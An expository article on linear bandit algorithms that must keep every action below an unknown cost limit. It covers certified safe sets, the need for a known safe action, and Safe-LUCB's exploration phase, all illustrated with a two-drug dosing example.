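# Linear bandits in which every action must satisfy an unknown safety constraint

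## What is a linear bandit with a safety constraint on every action?

A bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, an algorithm called the learner picks one action and observes a noisy reward for that action only. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over many rounds, so it must divide them between actions that have given high rewards so far and actions it knows little about. The name comes from slot machines, once nicknamed one-armed bandits. In a linear bandit, each action is a vector, a list of d numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights the learner does not know. Because all actions share the same weights, the learner can use each observed reward to learn about actions it has never tried.

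With a safety constraint, each action has a cost as well as a reward. The average cost, like the average reward, is a weighted sum with unknown weights. Every action the learner takes must have an average cost below a fixed limit, even in the first round, before the learner knows which actions are costly. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) gives the example of drug dosing, where the reward is how well a treatment works, the cost is its toxicity, and the limit is the most toxicity that the doctors will accept. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the example of a company that wants its app notifications to engage customers without driving too many of them to opt out.

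### The problem, round by round

In round t the learner chooses an action x_t from a known set of d-dimensional vectors. It then observes two numbers:

R_t = ⟨x_t, θ*⟩ + noise  (the reward)

C_t = ⟨x_t, μ*⟩ + noise  (the cost)

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, in which one multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The reward vector θ* and the cost vector μ* are fixed and unknown. The game lasts T rounds, a number called the horizon. The limit τ is known, and the learner must satisfy

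⟨x_t, μ*⟩ ≤ τ for every t from 1 to T, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The small number δ is the chance that anything goes wrong over all T rounds, not the chance of failure in each round.

The limit applies to the average cost of an action, so a single noisy measurement C_t may exceed it. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026), in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, point out that if the cost signal is 1 when something fails and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of failure, so the constraint caps that probability. Dragazis and Pacchiano consider a limit on the average too weak when the noise grows with the dose, so they constrain the measured cost instead.

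The yardstick for the learner is regret. Let x* be the best safe action, the one with the highest average reward among all actions whose true average cost is at most τ. Regret is the reward lost by not playing x* throughout:

Reg(T) = ⟨x* − x_1, θ*⟩ + … + ⟨x* − x_T, θ*⟩.

This sum uses average rewards and leaves out the noise, so some authors call it pseudo-regret. A useful algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round goes to zero.

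Proving guarantees requires a few more assumptions, which most papers share. The lengths of θ* and μ* are at most a known number S, and the length of every action is at most L. The noise has mean zero given everything that came before, and it is σ-sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The learner also knows one safe action x0 in advance, with reward r0 and cost c0 < τ, because it must respect the limit from its first move.

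Versions of the problem differ in what the learner sees. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) gave the first formulation with a regret guarantee. In it, one unknown vector governs both reward and cost, a known matrix links the two, and the learner never observes the cost. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) introduced the separate vector μ* and the noisy cost measurements. Pacchiano and colleagues let the set of available actions change from round to round, as when each round involves a new patient.

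### The running example

Cancer researchers often test two drugs together. According to *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs*, the aim of an early trial of this kind is to find the dose combination whose probability of a serious toxic reaction is closest to a target set in advance. The running example is a simplified problem loosely based on this task. A clinic already uses a standard combination of drugs A and B. An action x = (x₁, x₂) changes the standard doses of A and B by x₁ and x₂, in scaled units. The clinic considers every x in the unit disc, that is, every x of length at most 1.

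The learner does not know the true vectors, θ* = (1, 0) and μ* = (0.8, 0.6). Drug A improves the outcome, drug B makes no difference to it, and both raise toxicity. The limit on added toxicity is τ = 0.4. The safe action is the standard combination, x0 = (0, 0), with r0 = 0 and c0 = 0. Real dose–response curves are rarely straight lines, but assuming they are makes the problem tractable.

| Action | Reward | Cost | Safe? |
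|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the standard combination | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (0.5, 0), a moderate rise in A | 0.5 | 0.4 | yes, exactly at the limit |
| (0.870, −0.493), more A and less B | 0.870 | 0.4 | yes, exactly at the limit |
| (1, 0), the largest rise in A | 1 | 0.8 | no |

Without the constraint, the best action would be (1, 0), which has twice the permitted cost. The best safe action is x* = (0.870, −0.493), where the edge of the disc meets the line of actions that cost exactly 0.4. It keeps 87% of the reward by lowering the dose of B to allow a higher dose of A. Shrinking (1, 0) towards the standard combination until it is safe gives (0.5, 0), which keeps only half the reward. To find x*, the learner has to know how B contributes to toxicity, even though B doesn't affect the reward.

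Staying with the standard combination gives a regret of 0.870 per round, or 8,700 over 10,000 rounds. Playing (1, 0), which is unsafe, gives a regret of −0.130 per round because its reward is higher than that of the best safe action. A low regret therefore means little unless the learner has also kept to the limit.

The remaining constants are S = L = 1, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The noise level σ = 0.1 suits a graded toxicity score. For a yes-or-no signal, the standard noise bound is σ = 0.5, which would make learning slower.

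### Other kinds of limit

A limit on every action rules out (1, 0). A limit on a policy's average cost applies to the random rule the learner uses to pick its action, so a coin toss between (0, 0) and (1, 0) passes, with an average cost of 0.4. A limit on a running total applies to the whole history, so the learner can act cautiously in some rounds and choose high-cost actions later. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, consider this last kind inappropriate where the constraint has to hold in every round. It does have medical uses. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (2020) presents a trial design that keeps the average toxicity over all patients below a threshold, so individual patients may receive a dose whose toxicity exceeds it.

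### Safety margin and slack at the optimum

Two distances to the limit affect how hard an instance is. The safety margin, τ − c0, is the distance between the known safe action and the limit, and it is 0.4 in the running example. The slack at the optimum, τ − ⟨x*, μ*⟩, is the distance between the best safe action and the limit, and it is zero in the same example.

Papers name these quantities inconsistently. Pacchiano and colleagues call the first one the "safety gap", while Amani and colleagues use that name for the second. Zhang and colleagues call the margin the "safety slack" of the known safe action. Gangrade and Saligrama use "safety margin" for the room below the limit at any action, known or not. So a bound that gets worse as the "safety gap" shrinks could depend on either of two unrelated quantities.

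Zero slack is the normal case. Suppose the action set is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the constraint rules out the best unconstrained action. If x* had some slack, the learner could move a short way from x* towards that better action, gain reward and stay within the limit, so x* would not be the best safe action. On a convex set, then, the slack is positive only if the constraint doesn't change the optimum, as with τ = 0.9 in the example, where (1, 0) is safe with 0.1 to spare. On a finite list of actions, slack can be positive even when the constraint changes the optimum.

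### Estimating the two vectors

The learner estimates θ* and μ* from its past observations by regularised least squares. The estimate of θ* before round t is the vector θ that minimises the sum of squared errors (R_s − ⟨x_s, θ⟩)² over the earlier rounds s, plus a penalty λ‖θ‖² that keeps the answer well defined when data are few. The solution has a closed form. Define the matrix

V_t = λI + x_1x_1ᵀ + … + x_{t−1}x_{t−1}ᵀ,

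where I is the identity matrix. Then

θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ (R_1x_1 + … + R_{t−1}x_{t−1}),  μ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ (C_1x_1 + … + C_{t−1}x_{t−1}).

The matrix V_t records which directions the learner has explored and how thoroughly. The running example uses λ = 1. Suppose the learner plays (0.3, 0), a safe action with cost 0.24, a hundred times. Then V_t has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which reflects plenty of information about drug A and none about drug B. The cost estimate is about (0.72, 0), while the true value is (0.8, 0.6). The first entry is a little low because the penalty pulls it towards zero. The second is zero because the learner has never tried drug B.

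A safety guarantee needs a statement of how wrong such estimates can be. The standard one comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true vector θ* lies in the set

{θ : (θ − θ̂_t)ᵀ V_t (θ − θ̂_t) ≤ β_t²} for all t at once,

with the radius

β_t = σ √( d · log( (1 + (t − 1)L²/λ) / δ ) ) + √λ · S.

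The set is an ellipsoid around the estimate, short in directions that the learner has explored and long in the others. The first term of β_t accounts for noise and the second for the bias from the penalty. The same guarantee holds for μ*, with an ellipsoid around μ̂_t. With δ = 0.01 for each, both ellipsoids contain the true parameters throughout the run with probability at least 98%. Using δ = 0.005 for each raises this to 99%.

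The proof is delicate because the learner's choices depend on earlier noise, so the observations are not independent samples. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that several earlier authors overlooked this and made errors. Their proof treats the accumulated noise as a martingale, a process with no predictable drift, and bounds its size relative to V_t. Because the safety constraint applies in every round, the bound needs to hold for all t at once. If it held only for each round separately, the chance of failure would add up over the rounds.

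For a single action the ellipsoid turns into an interval. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the true cost of x differs from the estimate ⟨x, μ̂_t⟩ by at most

β_t √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x),

and the same holds for its reward. This quantity is the confidence width of x. The square root is the length of x weighted by the inverse of V_t, which is small when the learner has often played in the direction of x. In the running example β_t rises only from 1.30 in round 1 to 1.53 in round 10,000, so almost all learning shows up in the square root. After the hundred plays of (0.3, 0), the width is 0.45 for the action (1, 0) and still 1.43 for (0, 1).

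One more fact about these widths carries most regret proofs, with or without safety. For actions of length at most 1 and λ ≥ 1, the sum of √(x_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ x_t) over T rounds is at most

√( 2dT · log(1 + T/(λd)) ),

whatever actions the learner plays. The literature calls this the elliptical potential lemma. The argument runs through the determinant of V_t. Playing x_t multiplies the determinant by 1 + x_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ x_t, so each round with a large width makes it grow by a large factor. But T actions of length at most 1 cannot raise it above (λ + T/d)^d. There is therefore a ceiling on the sum of the squared lengths, of order d log T, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns it into a ceiling of order √(dT log T) on the sum of the lengths. In plain terms, a learner cannot go on being surprised. If it keeps choosing actions it is unsure about, it soon ceases to be unsure.

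### Two ways to explore without a constraint

With these tools the problem without a safety limit has a short solution. The upper confidence bound method, UCB, adds the width to the estimate and plays the action with the highest plausible reward:

x_t maximises ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ + β_t √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x).

An action can score well because its estimated reward is high or because the learner knows little about it, so the rule needs no separate exploration step. This principle is usually called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

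The regret bound holds when θ* lies in its ellipsoid. The score of the best action is then at least its true reward, and the score of x_t is at least as high because x_t has the highest score. The score of x_t exceeds its true reward by at most twice its width, so the loss in round t is at most 2β_t √(x_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ x_t). Summing over rounds with the elliptical potential lemma gives a regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, with one √d from β_t and the other from the lemma.

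In the running example without its constraint, this argument gives a worst-case regret bound of about 1,780 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.18 per round, and about 23,300 over a million rounds, or 0.023 per round. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues simulated a problem much like this one, with actions in the two-dimensional unit ball and noise of 0.1, and found that their smaller confidence ellipsoids gave far lower regret than the older ones of Dani and co-authors. The size of the confidence set therefore affects regret in practice as well as in the bound, and with a safety limit it also determines which actions the learner may play.

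No algorithm can improve on d√T by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, attribute this lower bound to Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, who proved it for actions on the unit sphere. The bound also applies to the safe problem, which includes the case where the constraint rules out no actions.

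Thompson sampling explores by chance instead. The learner draws a random vector near its estimate and plays the action that would be best if that vector were the truth. Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári (2026), in *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations*, write the rule as

x_t maximises ⟨x, θ̃_t⟩, where θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η_t

and η_t is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The noise is large in directions that the learner has not explored, so these get their turn. The attraction is computational. Once the learner has drawn θ̃_t, it only has to maximise a linear function, whereas UCB has to maximise a linear function plus a curved bonus, which can be intractable even on a convex set.

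Sampling adds a factor of √d to the theoretical regret bound, which becomes order d^(3/2)√T. Textbook Bayesian sampling would use σ in place of β_t, which makes the noise smaller by a factor of about √(d log t). The standard proofs need the larger noise because they require the sampled vector to be optimistic with some fixed probability in every round. Kitamura and colleagues simplified the proof by replacing the random term with its absolute value, and obtained a bound of the same order. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) also obtains this order, by deliberately multiplying the weight of the data by 1/d when the learner computes the posterior.

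Whether the extra noise is necessary depends on the shape of the action set. Abeille and colleagues describe instances, constructed by other authors, with a "trap" action that gives a low reward and no information. Thompson sampling without the extra noise can get stuck on this action, and its regret then grows linearly in T. Abeille and colleagues also prove that the same method has regret of order d√T, up to a logarithmic factor, on smooth, strongly convex sets, which are roughly those without corners or flat sides. The unit disc is such a set, but the safe part of the disc in the running example is not, because the limit cuts the disc along a straight line and leaves two corners, one of which is x*.

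Both methods require that the learner be free to play any action in the set, including the best one. Under a safety constraint, the learner may play only actions whose cost it can show to be within the limit. In round 1 of the running example, the cost estimate is zero and the width of x* is 1.30, so the confidence interval for the cost of x* runs from −1.30 to 1.30, which extends above the limit of 0.4.

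## Why must the learner know a safe action before it starts?

The limit applies from round 1, when the learner has no measurements, so its first action can depend only on prior knowledge and chance. Suppose the clinic in the running example had to change its doses by exactly one unit, making the action set the unit circle instead of the whole disc. The learner knows that μ* has length at most 1 but doesn't know its direction. If μ* has length 1, about 63% of the circle is safe. But every action on the circle is unsafe for some cost vectors, because an action has a cost of 1 when μ* equals it.

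Choosing the first action at random doesn't help. If the direction of μ* is drawn uniformly, any action the learner plays first has a 37% chance of a cost above 0.4. Any rule for choosing that action therefore fails 37% of the time on average over directions, and at least 37% of the time for some direction. The guarantee allows a failure rate of only δ = 0.01 over the whole run, so no algorithm can meet it here, however well it learns later.

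Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, treat this limitation as obvious and avoid it by giving the learner a baseline action it knows is safe. Pacchiano and colleagues call such an action "absolutely necessary". Gangrade and Saligrama agree that it is necessary if no violation is allowed, but algorithms that let the total violation grow slowly do not need one.

### Why a safe action alone is not enough

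In a multi-armed bandit, the learner chooses from a list of unrelated actions, called arms. This is a linear bandit in which each arm has its own coordinate, so the cost of arm i is entry i of μ*. Playing the safe arm n times raises one diagonal entry of V_t from λ to λ + n and leaves the others unchanged. Every other arm therefore keeps a cost estimate of zero and a confidence width of β_t/√λ, which is at least 1.30 with the constants of the running example. The learner can't show that a second arm costs less than 0.4 without playing it, and playing it might break the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that the problem has no solution for multi-armed bandits, unless the limit applies only to the average cost of a randomised policy.

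Shared weights alone don't remove the difficulty. Adding the standard combination (0, 0) to the unit circle gives the learner a safe action with a margin of 0.4. But playing (0, 0) adds nothing to V_t and produces measurements that are pure noise, so the learner can't find out which other actions are safe and has to keep playing (0, 0) permanently.

### Short steps from the safe action

In both cases, the learner lacks a set of actions close to the safe one. A set is star-convex around a point x0 if it contains the segment from x0 to each of its points. Every convex set containing x0 is star-convex around x0, and so is a union of segments that meet at x0, although such a union is usually not convex.

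On such a set the learner can pick any action x and go only a fraction ρ of the way towards it, playing x0 + ρ(x − x0). Because costs are linear, the cost of this mixture is

(1 − ρ)c0 + ρ⟨x, μ*⟩.

The learner doesn't know ⟨x, μ*⟩, but it knows that no action costs more than SL. The mixture is therefore safe whenever

ρ ≤ (τ − c0) / (SL − c0).

In the running example this fraction is 0.4, so before it has any data, the learner can go 40% of the way towards any action in the disc. Whenever the safety margin is positive, the learner can take some step in every available direction.

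Linearity also makes short steps informative. If the learner knows c0, it can subtract the known part of the measured cost and divide by ρ to estimate the full cost of x with noise σ/ρ. Reaching a given precision this way takes 1/ρ² times as many rounds as playing x itself, or 6.25 times as many when ρ = 0.4. If c0 were 0.36, the margin would be 0.04, the first step would be 0.0625 and the factor would be 256. As the estimates improve, the learner can take longer steps, which give more information per round.

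Khezeli and Bitar explore in this way. Their constraint is a floor on the expected reward, which is the same kind of limit with the sign reversed. They call the gap between the baseline's guaranteed reward and the floor an "exploration budget". Their algorithm first mixes the baseline with random actions, and later explores around whichever safe action has the highest guaranteed reward.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) uses the same device with a reward floor of (1 − α)r, where r is the baseline's reward. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) gives an explicit step length ρ, of the form αr/(S + r), from the baseline towards a random unit vector. That vector's reward could be as low as −S, so the step loses at most ρ(S + r) = αr, the maximum loss the floor permits.

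### The certified set

Once the learner has data, it can replace the crude bound SL with its estimates. With high probability μ* lies in the ellipsoid of radius β_t around μ̂_t, so an action is safe if its cost is within the limit for every vector in that ellipsoid. The certified set consists of the actions that pass this test:

{x in the action set : ⟨x, v⟩ ≤ τ for every v in the ellipsoid}.

The learner only has to check the worst vector, which raises the cost of x above its estimate by exactly the confidence width. The test therefore becomes

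⟨x, μ̂_t⟩ + β_t √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x) ≤ τ.

A large width makes UCB more likely to choose an action, but here it makes the action harder to certify as safe. Moradipari and colleagues, in their work on Thompson sampling, note that the closed form makes the certified set easy to compute. The left side is a convex function of x, so if the action set is convex, the certified set is too.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains μ* in all rounds at once, so a learner that plays only certified actions stays within the limit in every round. For the same reason, an action that passes the test once remains safe to play, even if it fails the test later.

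The certified set is smaller than the true safe set, which Amani and colleagues describe as unavoidable. When the slack at the optimum is zero, the certified set excludes x*, because the highest plausible cost of x* is at least τ and in practice above it. The learner can approach x* but can't expect to certify it.

### The certified set in the running example

In round 1 the estimate μ̂_1 is zero and V_1 is the identity matrix, so the closed form certifies every action of length up to τ/β_1 = 0.4/1.30, or about 0.31. The learner can certify longer actions without any statistics, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the constraint value of an action x by S‖x‖. Every action of length up to τ/S = 0.4 is therefore safe.

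The first disc is smaller because β_1 includes an allowance of 0.30 for noise, even when there are no data. The algorithm in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) uses both tests. When it shrinks an action to make it safe, it keeps the greater of the two lengths the tests allow.

The certified set doesn't grow equally in all directions. After the hundred plays of (0.3, 0) in the earlier example, the closed form certifies increases in drug A of up to 0.34 and every reduction in A down to (−1, 0), whose highest plausible cost is −0.27. It certifies changes in drug B alone of only up to 0.28, less than in round 1, because β_t has risen and the learner still knows nothing about B.

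To get near x*, the learner has to try both drugs. It could alternate between (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4), which the norm bound certifies as safe from the start. If the noise averages out, the closed form certifies actions up to 55% of the way from the standard combination to x* after 200 rounds, 78% after 2,000 and 88% after 10,000.

### What papers assume the learner knows

The weakest assumption is that the action set contains the origin and that τ is positive. Every linear function is zero at the origin, so the constraint holds there with a margin of τ. Moradipari and colleagues make this assumption. Pacchiano and colleagues note that their proof also requires the action set to contain a ball of radius τ/S around the origin.

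Dragazis and Pacchiano's dosing model includes a known safe action, a dose of zero, which has no effect and no toxicity, although they present their method as needing no prior knowledge of one. They also derive a range of safe first doses from bounds on the cost vector and on the patient's measurements. This range must allow for noise because their limit applies to the measured cost.

Amani and colleagues use the norm bound S, which somebody has to supply, to define a seed set from which their algorithm draws its first actions at random. When reward and cost have the same weights, this set is the part of the action set within τ/S of the origin. A clinic that cautiously chose S = 2 would start with a disc of radius 0.2. With S = 0.5, the radius would be 0.8, and the disc would contain actions that cost twice the limit.

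The seed set can also be empty. Suppose every patient needs at least 0.42 more units of drug A, so the clinic can use only the part of the disc with x₁ ≥ 0.42. The ball of radius 0.4 doesn't reach this region, so the learner must be given a safe action, such as (0.45, 0), whose cost is 0.36. Pacchiano and colleagues have this kind of situation in mind, and their safe action might be a company's current strategy, whose reward and cost the company already knows.

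If the safe action x0 is not the origin, its known cost c0 also determines the component of μ* along x0. Any action x is the sum of a part along x0, which costs c0⟨x, x0⟩/‖x0‖², and a perpendicular part x⊥, so the learner has to estimate costs in only d − 1 dimensions. The closed form of Pacchiano and colleagues uses the known cost in place of an estimate along x0, so only x⊥ contributes to the confidence width. The safe action has no perpendicular part, so it always belongs to the certified set.

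For the clinic with x0 = (0.45, 0), the known cost means that drug A adds 0.8 per unit. The test in round 1 is

0.8x₁ + 1.21|x₂| ≤ 0.4,

and it certifies a small triangle with corners at (0.5, 0), (0.42, 0.05) and (0.42, −0.05). The general formula makes no use of c0 and wouldn't certify even x0, to which it gives a highest plausible cost of 0.59.

### Estimating an unknown margin

A clinic may know that its standard treatment is tolerable without knowing the safety margin, which is how far the treatment is below the limit. According to *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022), methods that choose only from a set of actions certified as safe all require a known safe action and a known lower bound on its margin. More recent algorithms estimate the margin from data.

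Pacchiano and colleagues do this by playing x0 repeatedly and averaging the measured costs. After t plays, with high probability, the average is within

w_t = σ √( 2 log(2T/δ) / t )

of the true cost c0. The learner stops when the average plus 3w_t is at most τ. At that point c0 + 2w_t ≤ τ, so w_t is at most half the margin, and the estimated margin is between half and one and a half times the true one. The learner is also certain to stop once w_t falls to a quarter of the margin. The number of plays is therefore between 8 and 32 times

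σ² log(2T/δ) / (τ − c0)².

The learner estimates r0 in the same way, comparing it with the highest possible reward, which Pacchiano and colleagues set at 1. Each play of x0 adds at most 1 − r0 to the regret. When the margin τ − c0 is smaller than 1 − r0, the regret of this phase is of order log(T/δ) · (1 − r0)/(τ − c0)². The learner keeps the data for its later estimates of θ* and μ*.

Suppose the clinic that starts from (0.45, 0) doesn't know that action's cost. The margin is 0.04, and with T = 10,000 the learner needs between about 730 and 2,900 plays. Each play loses 0.42 compared with x*, so the regret is between roughly 300 and 1,200. With a margin of 0.4, 30 plays would be enough.

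Gangrade and Saligrama instead maintain upper and lower bounds on the margin and stop when the lower bound is at least half the upper one, which also takes on the order of 1/(τ − c0)² rounds. Their algorithm then returns to x0 whenever its uncertainty about the cost of x0 exceeds a third of the estimated margin. This second check can take many rounds. In the clinic's case, an algorithm using the general closed form would need about 1,300 plays of (0.45, 0) before it certified that action. Zhang and colleagues adapt this approach to learners with quantum feedback, and they too assume a known safe action but not a known margin.

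### A safe action on the limit, and gaps in the action set

All these methods require τ − c0 to be positive. If τ = 0 in the running example, the standard combination lies exactly on the limit. Any other first action is unsafe for half of the possible directions of μ*, and the learner can't tell which half contains the true one. It therefore has to stay at the origin, where it learns nothing. The best safe action is (0.6, −0.8), so the learner loses 0.6 in every round.

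Khezeli and Bitar exclude this case by requiring the floor to be strictly below the baseline's guaranteed reward. Very small margins are nearly as bad. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that worst-case regret can grow linearly in T when the margin is of order 1/√T. But a safe action on the limit does no harm if the learner also knows one strictly inside it. In the original example, (0.5, 0) is on the limit, but the learner can explore from the origin.

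Whether a gap in the action set stops the learner depends on what it can learn from the actions on its side of the gap. Suppose the clinic's action set is the disc of radius 0.4 plus one isolated combination, (0.8, −0.6), which has a cost of 0.28. The learner can measure the effects of both drugs inside the disc. If it alternates between (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) and the noise averages out, it can certify the isolated combination as safe in fewer than 2,000 rounds and move straight to it. If the disc were replaced by a segment along drug A, the learner could never measure the effect of drug B, so it could not certify the isolated combination.

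Suppose instead that the isolated combination is (0.870, −0.493), the x* of the full disc. Its cost is exactly at the limit, so the learner can't expect to certify it however much data it collects. The best remaining action is (0.4, 0), which loses 0.47 per round. On the full disc, the learner could play actions closer and closer to x*, so its loss per round would shrink. Pacchiano and colleagues let their algorithm run on any action set that contains x0, because certified actions are safe whatever the set's shape, but they prove their regret bound only for sets that are star-convex around x0.

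## Does it help to explore first and optimise afterwards?

If UCB is simply restricted to actions certified as safe, its regret can grow linearly in T, because it may never collect the constraint data it needs to certify more actions. In each round, this version of UCB plays the certified action with the highest plausible reward. With high probability, it never violates the safety constraint.

### How UCB gets stuck

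Suppose again that the learner in the running example has played (0.3, 0) a hundred times. If the noise averages out, its reward estimate is (0.9, 0) and its cost estimate is (0.72, 0). For any certified action, the estimated cost plus the width is at most 0.4, so the width is at most 0.4 − 0.72x₁. The UCB score is the estimated reward plus the same width, so it is at most

0.9x₁ + 0.4 − 0.72x₁ = 0.4 + 0.18x₁.

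The certified action with the largest x₁ therefore scores highest. This is (0.34, 0), because any change in drug B would add width and leave less room for drug A. Playing it gives the learner more data about drug A and none about drug B, so the same calculation applies in the next round. As long as the estimated reward of drug A exceeds its estimated cost, the learner never tries drug B. Its actions approach (0.5, 0), and it loses about 0.37 per round for the rest of the run.

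Without the constraint, the learner would choose drug B because it knows little about that drug, and (0, 1) would score 1.43 while (1, 0) would score only 1.35. Under the constraint, width still adds to an action's score, but it also uses up room below the limit. One unit of that room yields one unit of bonus through drug B, or 0.9/0.72 = 1.25 units of estimated reward through drug A, so the learner uses all of it on drug A.

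Amani and colleagues simulated a similar failure on a square of actions. The best action was far inside the safe region, with a constraint value about 3.2 below the limit of 0.9. After 50,000 rounds of UCB on the certified set, the set still did not contain the best action.

### The regret of safety

The standard proof for UCB breaks at one step. Write U_t(x) for the UCB score of x. The loss in round t is the sum of two parts:

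⟨x* − x_t, θ*⟩ = [⟨x*, θ*⟩ − U_t(x_t)] + [U_t(x_t) − ⟨x_t, θ*⟩].

Even with the safety constraint, the sum of the second bracket is still bounded by a term of order d√T. In ordinary UCB the first bracket is never positive, because x_t scores at least as high as x*. If x* lies outside the certified set, the learner can't choose it, so x_t may score lower and the first bracket can be positive. Amani and colleagues call the first bracket the regret of safety.

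In the stuck example, (0.34, 0) has a score of 0.46 and x* has a reward of 0.87, so the regret of safety is 0.41. The ordinary part of the regret is 0.12. As the learner repeats itself, the ordinary part shrinks to zero and the regret of safety settles at 0.37.

### What Safe-LUCB knows and observes

Amani and colleagues avoid this trap by having the learner explore at random first. They designed their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, for their original setting, in which the learner sees only rewards and knows a matrix B such that μ* = Bᵀθ*. The cost of x is then ⟨Bx, θ*⟩, so the learner can estimate it from rewards alone. An action belongs to the certified set if

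⟨Bx, θ̂_t⟩ + β_t √((Bx)ᵀ V_t⁻¹ Bx) ≤ τ.

For the clinic, this assumption would mean knowing in advance that the cost vector is the reward vector rotated by 37 degrees, which is hardly plausible for benefit and toxicity. The assumption is easier to accept in the paper's motivating example, a power grid, where an operator manages demand to reduce costs and demand also determines whether the grid stays within its operating limits.

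The same algorithm works for a learner that measures costs and estimates μ* separately, as in the running example. The formulas below are for that case and leave out B. In the original setting, the norm of B (the largest factor by which B stretches any vector) multiplies the cost widths.

### The exploration phase

For the first T' rounds, Safe-LUCB draws actions independently at random from the seed set, which is the disc of radius 0.4 in the running example. The rewards do not affect these draws. Drawing only from the edge of the disc is better than drawing from all of it, because longer actions give more information.

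This phase is meant to raise the smallest eigenvalue of V_t, which measures how much data the learner has about its least explored direction. If that eigenvalue is m, the width of any action x is at most β_t‖x‖/√m. A large m therefore makes every width small, including the width of x*, which the learner can't yet play.

Let λ₋ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the random draws. For draws from a sphere of radius r it equals r²/d, which is 0.08 in the running example. After T' draws, the smallest eigenvalue of V_t is about λ + λ₋T' on average. Amani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at least

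λ + λ₋T'/2, provided that T' ≥ (8L²/λ₋) log(d/δ).

The proof uses a matrix version of the Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sum of independent random matrices can fall below its mean. To keep the matrices independent, the learner ignores its data when choosing actions in this phase. Later actions depend on earlier observations, so the Chernoff bound doesn't apply to them. But they can only add to V_t, so the eigenvalue bound from the first phase holds for the rest of the run.

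In the running example, the condition requires at least 530 rounds. After 1,000 plays on the circle of radius 0.4, both eigenvalues of V_t are about 81, and their proven lower bound is 41. With β_t at 1.48, the width for a unit-length action is about 1.48/9 = 0.16. If the cost estimate is exact, the highest plausible cost of x* is 0.56, and the learner can certify as safe the action that lies about 0.71 (0.4/0.56) of the way from the standard combination to x*.

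After round T', the learner switches to UCB on the certified set and updates its estimates after every play. We still have to choose T', the length of the first phase.

### When the best safe action has known slack

Suppose the slack at the optimum is a known positive number Δ. The true cost of x* is τ − Δ. Its estimated cost is higher by at most one width, and its highest plausible cost by at most two. So x* belongs to the certified set as soon as twice its width is at most Δ. Combined with the eigenvalue bound, this gives the required length of the first phase:

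T' ≥ 8L²β_T²/(λ₋Δ²) − 2λ/λ₋.

Only β_T² depends on the horizon, and it grows like log T. After the exploration phase, the regret of safety is never positive, and the algorithm performs like ordinary UCB. With rewards between −1 and 1, the exploration phase adds at most 2T' to the regret. For large enough T, the total regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as without a constraint.

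Amani and colleagues also describe a version in which T' doesn't depend on T. The learner keeps the intersection of all its ellipsoids so far, so its certified set never shrinks and it has to certify x* only once.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari and colleagues) replaces the fixed exploration phase with a check in every round. The learner uses UCB if the smallest eigenvalue of V_t is at least (2Lβ_t/Δ)², and otherwise plays a random safe action. The regret is again of order √T up to logarithmic factors, and the learner still has to know Δ.

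### When the slack is zero or unknown

With zero slack, no exploration phase of reasonable length puts x* in the certified set. The learner can still certify a shorter action in the same direction. Let w be the width of x*. The highest plausible cost of x* is at most τ + 2w, so the shortened action αx* with

α = τ/(τ + 2w)

always passes the test. The score of x_t is at least the score of αx*, which is at least α times the reward of x*. The regret of safety is therefore at most 1 − α times the reward of x*, which is at most 2w/τ if no reward exceeds 1.

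The eigenvalue bound makes w of order 1/√T'. The two phases then pull in opposite directions. Exploration costs an amount proportional to T', and the regret of safety over the remaining rounds is of order T/√T'. The two are equal when T' is of order T^(2/3), so the regret is also of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms. The exact choice is

T' = (Lβ_T T / (τ√(2λ₋)))^(2/3),

or the minimum length for the eigenvalue bound, if that is larger. It doesn't involve the slack, so a learner that doesn't know the slack can use it too.

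The table applies both formulas to the clinic example, for exploration on the edge of the seed set. When the limit is raised to τ = 0.9, the best action is (1, 0) and the slack is 0.1.

| Case | Exploration rounds for T = 10,000 | Exploration rounds for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.9, slack of 0.1, known | 4,600 | 5,100 |
| τ = 0.9, slack of 0.1, unknown | 710 | 15,800 |
| τ = 0.4, no slack | 2,090 | 46,600 |

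Knowing the slack helps only over a long run. For T = 10,000 rounds, the formula for known slack would have the learner explore for almost half of the run, and the general formula gives a smaller regret bound. For a million rounds, the formula for known slack requires about a third as much exploration as the general formula.

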